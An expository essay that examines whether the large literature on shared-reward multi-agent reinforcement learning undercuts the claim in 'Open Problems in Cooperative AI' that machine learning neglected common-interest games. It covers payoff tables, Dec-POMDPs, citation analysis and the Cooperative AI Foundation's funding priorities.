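# Does cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning refute the claim that AI research neglected common-interest problems?

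## Shared, mixed and opposed interests

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in an environment where each one's results depend on what the others do. The agents may be warehouse robots, cars at a junction or units in a video game, and they may want the same thing, opposite things or something in between. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues wrote that machine learning had concentrated on games of pure conflict and left common-interest and mixed-motive games underexplored. Yet by then many researchers were already training teams of agents on a single shared reward, often on a benchmark made from the strategy game StarCraft. This appears to be a large body of work on common interest. Whether it refutes the claim depends partly on how much of it there was and partly on the meaning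 of "common interest" and "cooperative", terms that researchers do not all use in the same way.

### Agents, rewards and equilibria

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it tries different actions, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its observations to its next action (or to a probability for each possible action). The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end, so after winning a forty-move game it has to work out which moves led to the win.

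"The best policy" has a clear meaning for a single agent but not for two, because how well one agent's policy performs depends on the other's, and the other agent is learning too. Game theorists instead use two definitions, which Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) set out in the textbook *Multiagent Systems*. A best response is a strategy that gives an agent at least as high an expected payoff as any other it could play, with everyone else's strategies held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. An equilibrium is stable, since no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, but it can still be bad for every agent.

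### Three kinds of game

Dafoe and colleagues sort multi-agent situations by how the agents' payoffs are related. An increase in one agent's payoff always comes with an increase in the others' under pure common interest, and with a decrease in the other's under pure conflict. Mixed motive covers the wide range of situations in between, where interests partly agree and partly clash.

The smallest examples have two agents with two actions each. In the tables below, one agent picks the row and the other simultaneously picks the column. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff.

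For common interest, Shoham and Leyton-Brown take two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. Neither driver has any reason to deceive the other, so a single honest message would be enough to coordinate them. Without one, they can still crash. If each chooses a side by flipping a coin, they end up on the same side half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2 out of a possible 1. This is also an equilibrium, because both sides of the road are equally good against a driver who chooses at random. Two agents with identical interests can therefore get only half the payoff available to them, with neither able to improve it alone.

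The standard mixed-motive example is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating if the other defects. Each agent therefore does better by defecting whatever it expects the other to do, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation. Talking beforehand does not help, because each would still gain by breaking its word. Any payoffs in the same order give the same dilemma, though some authors also require that mutual cooperation produce the highest total, as it does here (6, against 5 when only one defects).

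A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Mixed-motive situations include social dilemmas, but also cases where no one is tempted to defect. For example, two friends may want to meet but prefer different places, with payoffs of 2 and 1 at one place, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing for either if they miss each other. Neither gains by standing the other up. They have a small bargaining problem, because they disagree only about which of two good equilibria to choose.

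Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Each agent shows one side of a coin. The row agent wins if the sides match; otherwise the column agent wins.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game and the two agents have nothing to cooperate about. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability 1/2 and wins nothing on average. Chess, Go and two-player poker are also zero-sum games.

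Pure conflict is rarer than the fame of those games suggests. A third player will usually give some pair a reason to work together, if only against the third. Even two players have some common interest in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct two-by-two games in a taxonomy cited by Dafoe and colleagues, which sorts games by how each player ranks the four outcomes. The term "zero-sum" is also less informative beyond two players because, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe, any game becomes zero-sum if you add a dummy player whose choices affect nobody and whose payoff cancels out everyone else's.

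### Common interest and shared reward

Two business partners who split every profit ninety to ten have a common interest in the firm, because whatever makes one richer makes the other richer, though by a different amount. A shared reward is a narrower condition, in which all agents receive the same reward for any given combination of actions. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game or a team game.

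Two agents' payoffs often differ even though the agents have the same preferences. Payoffs in game theory have no natural unit, so multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change what the agent prefers. For example, if two partners split profits nine to one, multiplying the junior partner's share by nine makes their payoffs identical.

The difference matters when agents rank the outcomes in the same order but space them differently. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one agent, and 0, 9 and 10 to another. The pair must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average to each agent, so the first wants to gamble (5 against 1) and the second does not (5 against 9). No rescaling removes that disagreement. Agents with a shared reward can never have it, because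 they value every gamble identically. The gap is modest, but it means that a method built for shared rewards does not automatically cover every common-interest problem.

Researchers use the word "cooperative" in different senses. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) uses it for the case in which all agents share a single reward. For Dafoe and colleagues, cooperation is possible wherever agents can improve their joint welfare, including in the prisoner's dilemma. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which now funds the program's research, reserves "fully cooperative" for settings where what is good for one agent is always equally good for another. That is close to Amato's usage and stricter than the founders' definition of common interest. The word "cooperative" in a paper's title therefore doesn't show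 whether the paper concerns a team with one reward or agents with partly rival aims.

*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into team-based and mixed-motive learning. It also describes a variant of the team setting in which each agent has its own reward function, possibly hidden from the others, while the objective is the average of all the rewards. The individual rewards may conflict, but the designer's choice of objective gives the agents a common interest. Agents that work to maximise the average effectively share a reward, so they have no incentive to defect.

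### Games between two teams

Several well-known results in multi-agent learning come from games that are both shared-reward within each team and zero-sum between teams. Examples include Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for territory, and Capture the Flag. If each member of the winning team gets +1 and each member of the losing team gets −1, teammates always have identical payoffs and opponents always have opposite ones.

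If a single controller ran all five players on a side, this would be an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. It involves cooperation because the players on each team make their own decisions, based on their own views of the action. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, describing each team as a setting of pure common interest. Du and colleagues classify two-team games as mixed, as a combination of full cooperation and full competition. Anyone who tallies the literature has to choose between these classifications, and the choice can change the category of some of the field's most famous results.

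A two-team game becomes a simpler, shared-reward problem for one team when a fixed program plays the other side. The program doesn't learn, so it counts as part of the environment. The StarCraft benchmark has this form.

### The Dec-POMDP

A payoff table describes one simultaneous decision, but real teams act over many steps and rarely see the whole situation. The usual model of such teams is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the standard formalism for cooperative problems. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions.

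Picture two robots that search a smoke-filled building for an injured person, whom they can lift only together. In Amato's formulation the model has these parts:

- A finite set of agents, here the two robots.
- A set of states S, with probabilities for where things start. A state is a full description of the situation: where each robot is and where the person lies.
- A set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, such as moving or lifting. One action from every agent makes up a joint action **a**.
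- A transition function T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′. A robot that tries to climb the stairs may slip.
- A reward function R(s, **a**), which gives one number to the whole team: 1, say, when both robots lift in the right place, and 0 otherwise.
- A set of observations Oᵢ for each agent, such as what its camera can show of the room it is in.
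- An observation function, the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the state it led to. Smoke makes the cameras unreliable.
- A horizon H, the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step the agents act simultaneously, each receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent. Each agent's policy chooses actions based on that agent's own history of actions and observations. The best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

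The reward function, R, is the part of the model that matters to this dispute. In the more general partially observable stochastic game, each agent i has its own reward function, Rᵢ, so the model can represent a prisoner's dilemma as well as a rescue. In the Dec-POMDP, all agents share a single reward function, so they place the same value on every joint policy and none can profit at another's expense. But when one robot does something useful while the other wanders off, the shared reward doesn't show which of them earned it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

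A problem can be hard even when all the robots share one reward. If two robots each have just two actions and two possible observations, each can face 15 observation histories over four steps. Each robot then has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, deterministic policies, and the pair has about a billion joint policies. With a fifth step, the pair has more than four quintillion. Finding the best joint policy for a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case computation time grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential. The same task takes only polynomial time for a single agent that sees the full state. If all the robots saw the full state, the team could compute one central plan and give each member its part. Most of the difficulty comes from having to act separately on partial views, and it would remain however well the agents' interests agreed.

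### Centralised training, decentralised execution

Most methods for these problems exploit the fact that training usually happens in a simulator. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions, the shared reward, and often the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history of observations and actions. In the rescue example, the algorithm can use the injured person's location during training to evaluate a robot's moves, but the trained robot has to choose its moves without being given that location.

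Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls the idea in his title "quite vague" and says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He counts training as centralised if it uses any information or coordination that the agents will lack when they act. The idea predates deep learning. It came from work on planning in Dec-POMDPs, and before that from the team decision theory of the 1950s, in which one derives a plan for the whole team and then assigns each member a part.

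Centralized training with decentralized execution lies between two alternatives. In the first, one controller chooses every agent's action during execution as well as training. This requires fast and reliable communication, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so three robots with six actions each give the controller 216 joint actions to choose from at every step. In the second, each agent learns alone, using any single-agent method. This is the only option when there is no joint training phase and the agents first meet in the environment where they must perform.

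Centralised training can in principle also serve competitive or mixed settings, depending on what one assumes the agents can observe, but Amato judges that it fits most naturally with the cooperative case. A practical reason to agree with him is that someone must be able to pool all the agents' information. A company that owns both rescue robots can do this without asking anyone. If the robots belonged to two rival companies, each would have a different principal (the person or organisation it acts for), and each principal would have to give a competitor access to its robot's data and policy before training could begin.

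## What the cooperative-AI program said, and what it funds now

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is mostly about the skills that agents need in order to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues wrote it for a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They spend little more than a page on the claim that machine learning leaned towards zero-sum games (the zero-sum skew claim, for short), and use it to explain why those skills deserve work. They argue that situations of pure conflict are rare among possible games and probably rare in the real world too, yet research in machine learning and reinforcement learning has "focused heavily on conflicting-interest cases", especially two-player zero-sum games. Their examples are backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. From these and an analysis of citations, they infer that reinforcement learning has "underexplored opportunities"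 in mixed-motive and common-interest environments.

A few pages earlier, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" says that multi-agent reinforcement learning appears to be "naturally reorienting" towards common-interest games, including the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, and towards team games. It also describes growth in mixed-motive research, for example on alliance politics and tax policy. This is compatible with the word "underexplored", since a field can move towards a subject it has so far explored too little. But quoting only that word gives a stronger impression than the whole paper does. The paper was first drafted in August 2019 and released in December 2020, which may account for some of the unevenness.

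Their survey of older work also makes it hard to believe that researchers had ignored common interest. In 1997 the computer scientist Sarit Kraus was already urging colleagues to study mixed-motive problems and not just problems of pure common interest, which would be odd advice if hardly anyone worked on common interest. Dafoe and colleagues also cite a 2005 review of machine learning for multi-agent cooperation, by Liviu Panait and Sean Luke, and remark that it mostly stays within pure common interest. In their own introduction, Dafoe and colleagues expect much research to keep focusing on pure common interest, and they ask for work on mixed motives to complement it.

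In 2021 four of the eight authors, with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. It criticizes the field's headline results and treats agents with a shared goal as the easy case. Its authors still wanted more research on cooperative games, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a news item from Larson's university, the University of Waterloo.

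Thore Graepel, who co-wrote both texts, also co-supervised a thesis that makes the argument at greater length. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) wrote that "most headline results have come from two-player zero-sum games" and that full cooperation is a particularly easy case, which sidesteps much harder problems. Yet in the literature review, Baumann reports that most work on multi-agent reinforcement learning concerns coordination or communication in the fully cooperative setting, with less emphasis on mixed motives. These claims are consistent, because the most publicized results can come from one kind of game while most researchers work on another.

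### Four claims under one name

The zero-sum skew claim can therefore mean at least four things, and the program's own texts support them to very different degrees.

| Claim | Support in the program's texts |
|---|---|
| The most famous results came from zero-sum games. | Strong. The authors list well-known examples. |
| Machine-learning researchers cite conflict games more than other researchers do. | Moderate. The citation analysis points this way, but its method is rough. |
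| Researchers neglected common-interest problems outright. | Weak. The word "underexplored" stands against several passages in the same paper. |
| Researchers neglected mixed-motive problems. | Fair. The texts agree on this, though they offer little measurement. |

Nobody seriously disputes the claim about famous results. A minor objection is that Dafoe and colleagues mention Dota 2, Capture the Flag and two other two-team games only in a footnote. Moving those four into the main list would make the list look less one-sided, but chess, Go and poker would still be on it. Iyad Rahwan, an MIT professor who did not write either founding text, made the same complaint in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*. He pointed out that most human interaction is not zero-sum and called this a "blind spot" for ambitious AI research. He too was talking about milestones, the games in which machines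 had beaten people.

The claim about mixed motives has held up better than the one about common interest. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a set of test environments for agents that both cooperate and compete, says in its introduction that benchmarks were mostly either fully cooperative or strictly competitive, with less systematic coverage of the cases in between. By that account, common interest is one of the two subjects researchers favoured. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) adds that researchers evaluate agents in existing mixed-motive environments, such as the test suite Melting Pot, but seldom train agents in them. These complaints call for some caution, because everyone quoted here on the shortage of mixed-motive research was proposing to do more of it. Still, researchers with the same incentive could have complained about a shortage of common-interest research in 2026,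 and neither of these papers does.

### The citation analysis

As well as giving famous examples, Dafoe and colleagues looked at what researchers cite. They used keywords, such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional", to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest. They then calculated how citations of these papers were divided among the three categories in economics, machine learning, reinforcement learning and other multi-agent research. Papers on conflicting interest made up around 10 to 15% of these citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

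A keyword search finds only research that uses the expected word, and shared-reward research goes by many names. A paper about a team of robots may speak of "decentralised control", "coordination" or "Dec-POMDPs" and never mention common interest. Searching for "cooperative" would also pick up what game theory calls cooperative or coalitional games, in which players can form binding coalitions but then have to divide the gains, so their interests are partly opposed. "Coalitional" is therefore a reasonable sign of mixed motives but a poor sign of common interest. The names of games can also mislead. If "StarCraft" was on the list, the search would have put a duel between two players in the same category as a team of units with one shared reward. The three published examples of keywords are too few to tell how often such mistakes happened, or in which direction. The search could just as easily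 have missed a theoretical paper on zero-sum games that names no particular game.

Citing a paper is also different from working on its subject. Researchers in many areas open with a sentence about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and then write about something unrelated. Dafoe and colleagues themselves cite six papers on backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft when they list the field's pure-conflict achievements. Under their method, those six citations would count as further evidence of the skew. Citations also lag behind research, because they accumulate on older papers. If the field was turning towards common-interest games around 2020, a count of citations would be slow to reflect it.

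If the sorting was accurate, though, machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers cited conflict games five to seven and a half times as often as economics papers did, as a share of their multi-agent citations, and about three times as often as other multi-agent papers did. This large difference supports the claim that these researchers pay more attention to conflict than the other two groups do. It doesn't show that conflict was their main subject, because 85 to 90% of their multi-agent citations went to other topics.

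Dafoe and colleagues don't report how much of that remainder went to common-interest problems. The two hypothetical fields below show why this figure matters.

| Share of multi-agent citations | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interest | 12% | 12% |
| Common interest | 45% | 3% |
| Mixed motives | 8% | 10% |
| No keyword matched | 35% | 75% |

The published result fits both fields equally well. In Field A, common interest is by far the largest subject, and a complaint that researchers had underexplored it would be baffling. In Field B, researchers cite conflict games four times as often as common-interest games, and the complaint would be fair. The method sorts papers into all three categories, so the figure that would distinguish the two fields was presumably available. To see whether machine learning was behind or ahead of economics and other multi-agent research on common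 interest, one would also need the same figure for each of them.

Dafoe and colleagues call their sorting a "rough proxy" and write only that the weighting "suggests" underexplored opportunities. But the published numbers don't support even that suggestion for common-interest games. An excess of conflict citations compared with economics could have displaced common-interest games, mixed-motive games or neither, and the numbers don't show which.

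### Why zero-sum games attracted research

The reasons researchers paid attention to zero-sum games offer some indirect evidence, because we can ask whether the same reasons would have kept them away from common-interest problems.

Dafoe and colleagues emphasise that two-player zero-sum games are unusually tractable. An agent can look for its minimax strategy, the one with the best worst case, and in these games a pair of such strategies is also a Nash equilibrium. For a game in table form, linear programming finds this strategy in polynomial time. The strategy also guarantees a minimum average payoff. In matching pennies, for example, an agent that shows heads at random half the time breaks even on average whatever its opponent does. If a zero-sum game has several equilibria, each agent can pick its strategy from a different one, and the two strategies will still form an equilibrium.

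Common-interest games lack this last property. In the driving game from the previous section, two drivers who each follow a different equilibrium will crash. So a researcher who wanted clean theory had a reason to study games like chess rather than teamwork, at least when team members have to choose separately.

Baumann adds reasons that have more to do with research practice. Zero-sum games are exciting, with a clear winner and loser. They are easy to use as benchmarks, since researchers only have to check whether the program beat its opponent. They also provide a natural curriculum, because a learner can face stronger opponents as it improves. They are also simpler to analyse than mixed-motive games.

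Some of this also applies to shared rewards. A team with one reward has one score, so researchers can compare two methods by score. The curriculum carries over less well, because a better opponent makes the task harder while a better teammate usually makes it easier. Mixed-motive games are the hardest to score. If one method gives two agents 6 and 2, and another gives them 4 each, the totals are equal and somebody has to decide whether the difference matters. Baumann notes that agents may disagree about what division is fair, and that one may see exploitation where another sees cooperation. If ease of measurement drove the choice of problems, we would expect plenty of zero-sum research, a fair amount of shared-reward research and a shortage of mixed-motive research.

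Work on zero-sum games has also helped with other kinds of games. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that poker research produced counterfactual regret minimisation, which shifts play towards the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. They also acknowledge that other researchers later used this method to improve results in mixed-motive settings.

### What 144 games can show

The program also has an argument that doesn't depend on what researchers have done. Almost all of the 144 distinct two-by-two games contain some common interest. If nearly every situation offers some chance to cooperate, the argument goes, research should not concentrate on the few games that offer none.

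In a two-by-two game, each player can rank the four outcomes from best to worst in 24 ways if there are no ties, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the two rows or the two columns of a table doesn't change the game, so each game appears four times among the 576, which leaves 144 distinct games. For any ranking one player has, exactly one of the other player's 24 possible rankings is identical to it (pure common interest) and exactly one is its reverse (pure conflict). Each type therefore makes up one game in 24, or 6 of the 144. The other 132 are mixed-motive games.

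Pure common interest is thus exactly as rare as pure conflict. If rarity is a reason to spend less time on zero-sum games, it is also a reason to spend less time on games in which everyone wants the same thing. The two are equally rare in larger games too. When two players have three actions each, there are nine outcomes and 362,880 ways to rank them, so each pure category contains only one game in 362,880. The argument supports research on mixed motives, which is what the program mostly calls for, but not the claim that common-interest games deserve more attention than they get.

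Dafoe and colleagues point out that the count understates the room for cooperation because it uses only rankings, and two players with opposed rankings may still gain from a side payment. Suppose one player values outcome X at 10 and outcome Y at 0, while the other values X at 0 and Y at 1. Their interests look entirely opposed, but if the first player can hand over 2 units when X occurs, they end up with 8 and 2, which both prefer to the 0 and 1 they get from Y. Pure conflict is therefore even rarer when players can make transfers.

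The count of possible games isn't enough by itself to decide what researchers should study. It treats every game as equally likely, but people create many games on purpose. A warehouse operator will usually give all its robots the same goal, and chess exists because people enjoy a fight with a clear result. The count also leaves out the stakes, so a quarrel over where to have lunch has the same weight as an arms race if the players' rankings of the outcomes follow the same pattern. Rare cases can also be very informative, as frictionless planes have been for physicists. The count does show that a field that studied only zero-sum games would have no experience with most of the ways in which interests can relate, which is a good reason to study a variety of games. Setting priorities also requires knowing which situations AI systems will actually face and how much can go wrong in them.

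### The Foundation's criteria

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, has to make such judgements when it decides what to fund. Its mission statement lists three criteria for a research direction: tractability, importance and neglectedness. Importance means how much the research would contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of humanity. To judge neglectedness, the Foundation asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" A subject with few past papers therefore isn't neglected in this sense if companies are about to invest heavily in it.

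In the Q&A for its *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it considers the most important cooperation failures to be those that occur when agents have different objectives. It is therefore "significantly less likely" to give a high impact score to fully cooperative work, in which agents share a reward. The same wording appears in the rules for its 2025 and 2026 PhD fellowships, so this is a settled policy.

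The policy gives fully cooperative work a lower priority but doesn't ban it. The Foundation's risk report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), still lists miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, alongside conflict and collusion. The two drivers who choose different sides of the road would be a simple example of miscoordination.

In the grant call, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives importance as its reason and discusses neglectedness separately, in an answer about research that could attract commercial funding. Its online course covers both together. There the Foundation gives importance and difficulty as reasons to focus on mixed motives, notes that most real-world interactions involve them, and adds that commercial incentives are more likely to drive progress in fully cooperative scenarios. A company that wants its own robots or software agents to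 work well together will pay for the research itself.

Self-driving cars have become a lower priority. In 2020 Dafoe and colleagues used them as the first of two extended illustrations of why cooperative AI matters. In its 2025 grant call, the Foundation gives coordination between autonomous vehicles as an example of the narrower applications it is less excited about. In one course exercise, students explain why the field might not focus on roads shared by human drivers and self-driving cars, "aside from saturation", which implies that many people already work on the problem.

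There is little evidence that the Cooperative AI Foundation changed its rules because it received too many applications from shared-reward researchers. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, the staff reported that a large majority of the year's proposals were out of scope, and blamed their own failure to explain what cooperative AI was. They had funded three projects, for about £660,000, and spent less than half of the year's grant budget even with two more awaiting revision. But they did not report how many of the rejected proposals concerned fully cooperative settings. Even insiders were often unsure of the field's boundaries. In a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, an employee of the Foundation wrote that people in the field did not agree on a single definition of it, and later commented that a rewritten version would put more emphasis on mixed motives.

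### The joint call of 2026

A larger funding call, worth up to $10 million, followed on 11 June 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes the call on its website but shares it with several partners. The Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists them as the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and the British government research funder ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the same partnership on the same day. Schmidt Sciences manages the operations, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Because the call is shared, its rules may not all reflect the Foundation's own views.

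One of those rules bears directly on shared-reward research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out solutions that rely on a single principal who governs and controls all the agents. The foundation says such solutions don't apply when different actors deploy agents that then interact. Centralised training has the same limitation when it depends on one party having access to every agent's data, as it usually does.

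However, the exclusion depends on who controls the agents, not on whether their interests agree. Two hospitals could deploy separate agents that both aim to get an ambulance to arrive as soon as possible. The rule would allow a method that helped those agents coordinate without a common controller, even though they have a common interest. A company could also create a mixed-motive problem among its own sales agents by giving them competing bonuses, but a solution in which the company overrules the agents would be out of scope.

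Other exclusions also rule out much mixed-motive research. The funders don't want work that mainly increases AI agents' capabilities, including general cooperative capabilities, without a clear safety motivation. They also turn away "toy systems", such as repeated matrix games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic populations of AI agents that use language and tools. A new learning rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, would probably fail that test. The call is best understood as a choice to fund work on safety problems that arise among many independently deployed agents. It gives little evidence of whether the funders think common-interest research was neglected.

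### From neglect to importance

The program has in practice conceded the objection on common interest. In 2020 its founders listed common-interest environments among the underexplored opportunities in reinforcement learning. The Foundation now expects commercial money to cover fully cooperative problems and gives them low priority in its own funding. The two positions are compatible, because the first concerns what researchers had done by 2020 and the second concerns who will pay for research after 2025. The field may also have filled a gap in between. But the Foundation's funding policy does not support the claim that common-interest problems are neglected today.

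The stronger argument for the program is now about the importance of the problems it studies. Counting shared-reward papers can't answer that argument, because the number of papers on a problem doesn't show how serious the problem is. At most, the size of the shared-reward literature refutes the claim that common-interest problems were neglected.

This argument was already present in 2020, when Dafoe and colleagues wrote that cooperative AI would point "away from zero-sum games and towards social dilemmas". For them, the central problems were those with several principals whose preferences all count. They described the pure common interest between a person and a fully aligned machine as an "edge case in the space of cooperation problems". The founders made a broad claim about neglect alongside a narrower judgement about what mattered most, and the Foundation has kept the judgement.

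That judgement still needs a defence. *Same Method, Different Task* defends it by claiming that cooperation is interesting only when defection pays. This is too strong, since two drivers can crash even when neither has anything to gain from it. The Foundation's more careful defence relies partly on how common mixed motives are. But the joint call acknowledges that most present-day cases of AI agents working with other agents involve teams under a single actor. Such teams needn't have a common interest, but they are the most natural place to find one. Mixed motives are plainly the normal case among people, firms and states. Whether they will be common among AI agents depends on a forecast that agents with different principals will meet far more often than they do now. The funders already see this beginning to happen, and the forecast seems reasonable.

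## How much shared-reward research there was

When Dafoe and colleagues released their paper in December 2020, researchers had been studying teams with a shared reward for more than twenty years. They had proved theorems about such teams, written long surveys and built several benchmarks. This literature was large, but nobody seems to have counted what share of all multi-agent research it made up.

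### From 1996 to 2006

Du and colleagues trace one model of such teams to a 1996 paper by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. In his multi-agent Markov decision process, several agents act at once, each sees the full state, and all receive the same reward. When the agents choose separately, they face the same coordination problem as the two drivers.

In 1998 Boutilier and Caroline Claus studied how agents might learn to do this. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two kinds of learner involved. An independent learner keeps a running estimate of the reward from each of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. A joint-action learner estimates the reward for each combination of actions, and predicts its partner's next action from how often the partner has chosen each action. Suppose the partner has driven on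 the left in seven of the ten rounds so far. A joint-action learner that knows the payoffs then expects a reward of 0.7 from driving on the left and 0.3 from driving on the right, so it drives on the left.

Claus and Boutilier conjectured, but did not prove, that both kinds of learner would settle into an equilibrium. The joint-action method is well defined for any game, including the prisoner's dilemma, but they considered it only for games with a shared reward. They evidently thought common interest was worth studying separately.

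Researchers next studied teams whose members see only part of the situation. In 2002, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, proved that a Dec-POMDP can be extremely hard to solve even with two agents. Most hardness results in computer science depend on an unproved assumption, such as that P and NP are different, but this proof ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm without one. Within about a year, other researchers had shown that it can be just as hard to find a policy guaranteed to be close to the best one.

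These papers were influential, but few like them existed yet. In their 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues put the whole AI literature on multi-agent reinforcement learning, across every type of game, at "only a couple of dozen papers". Single-agent learning had hundreds of papers, if not thousands.

Two years later, Panait and Luke's survey *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* described the number of cooperative papers as "large" and listed more than 300 references. The field was growing, but most of the difference probably comes from what the two surveys covered. Shoham and colleagues counted AI research on reinforcement learning in stochastic games, where the agents' joint actions determine both their rewards and the situation they face next. Panait and Luke also included robotics, complex systems and evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidate programs by selecting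 and mutating the best. Their references also include general works on machine learning, so not all of them are about cooperation.

Panait and Luke also define cooperation more broadly than shared reward. They count a project as cooperative if the experimenter designed it to encourage cooperation, even if the agents then fail to cooperate. Their running example is a group of robots that collect rock samples. The designer can divide the team's reward equally or reward each robot for the rocks it gathers itself. Under the second scheme, two robots might race for the same rock, which gives them a mixed-motive problem, but the project would still count as cooperative. The survey therefore shows that a large literature on cooperation existed by 2005, but not how much of it used a shared reward. Dafoe and colleagues read it as mostly about pure common interest, which suggests that much of it did.

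The most useful testimony from this period is in a later article by Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, which a journal published in 2007. They wrote that one could no longer describe the AI literature on multi-agent learning by listing the papers, as one could have done in 2003. They also divided the research into five agendas:

- computing properties of a game, such as its equilibria;
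- describing how people and other natural agents learn;
- finding out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another;
- designing agents that jointly control a system;
- designing an agent that earns a high reward among other agents, which may be learning too.

Research on shared rewards falls mainly under joint control, which Shoham and colleagues said had "attracted much attention in AI in recent years". They had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since they themselves studied how a single agent should act among others. They also judged that attempts to extend single-agent reinforcement learning had gone well in zero-sum and shared-reward games but less well in general-sum games, where the agents' interests can be related in any way. By their account, then, the research in 2006 was weaker on mixed motives than on shared rewards.

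### The deep-learning wave

In about 2016, researchers began training teams of agents with deep neural networks, which can handle far more situations than a table could list. An early example is *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Jakob Foerster and three co-authors. In it, each agent's network estimates the value of each action and produces a message for the agent's teammates.

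Foerster and his co-authors tried two ways to train agents to send messages. In one, an agent treats a message as another kind of action and learns by trial and error which messages tend to precede a reward. In the other, the training algorithm works backwards from the receiver's errors, through the communication channel, to the sender's network. The sender can then learn how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's estimate. After training, this feedback is no longer available and the agents use discrete messages. Both methods rely on the sender and receiver having the same reward, which gives the sender no reason to mislead the receiver.

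More methods for shared rewards followed, including QMIX in 2018, along with test environments. *Coopetition-Gym v1* lists four prominent cooperative benchmarks: the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, Hanabi, Overcooked and the Multi-Particle Environments, although the last also contains competitive tasks. All four existed before December 2020, so researchers that year already had several established environments for studying common-interest problems.

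Dafoe and colleagues remarked that the field was "naturally reorienting" towards common-interest games. That is a fair description of researchers who had come to multi-agent learning through Go and poker, but not of those who had been working on common-interest problems since the 1990s.

### How surveys divide the field

Surveys are another check, because writing one requires deciding what the field's main subjects are. *A comprehensive survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2008) sorted algorithms into those for fully cooperative, fully competitive and more general settings. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separated competitive from mixed settings and noted that most of the competitive literature concerns two agents. Du and colleagues wrote specifically about cooperation and gave one of their two main branches to teams.

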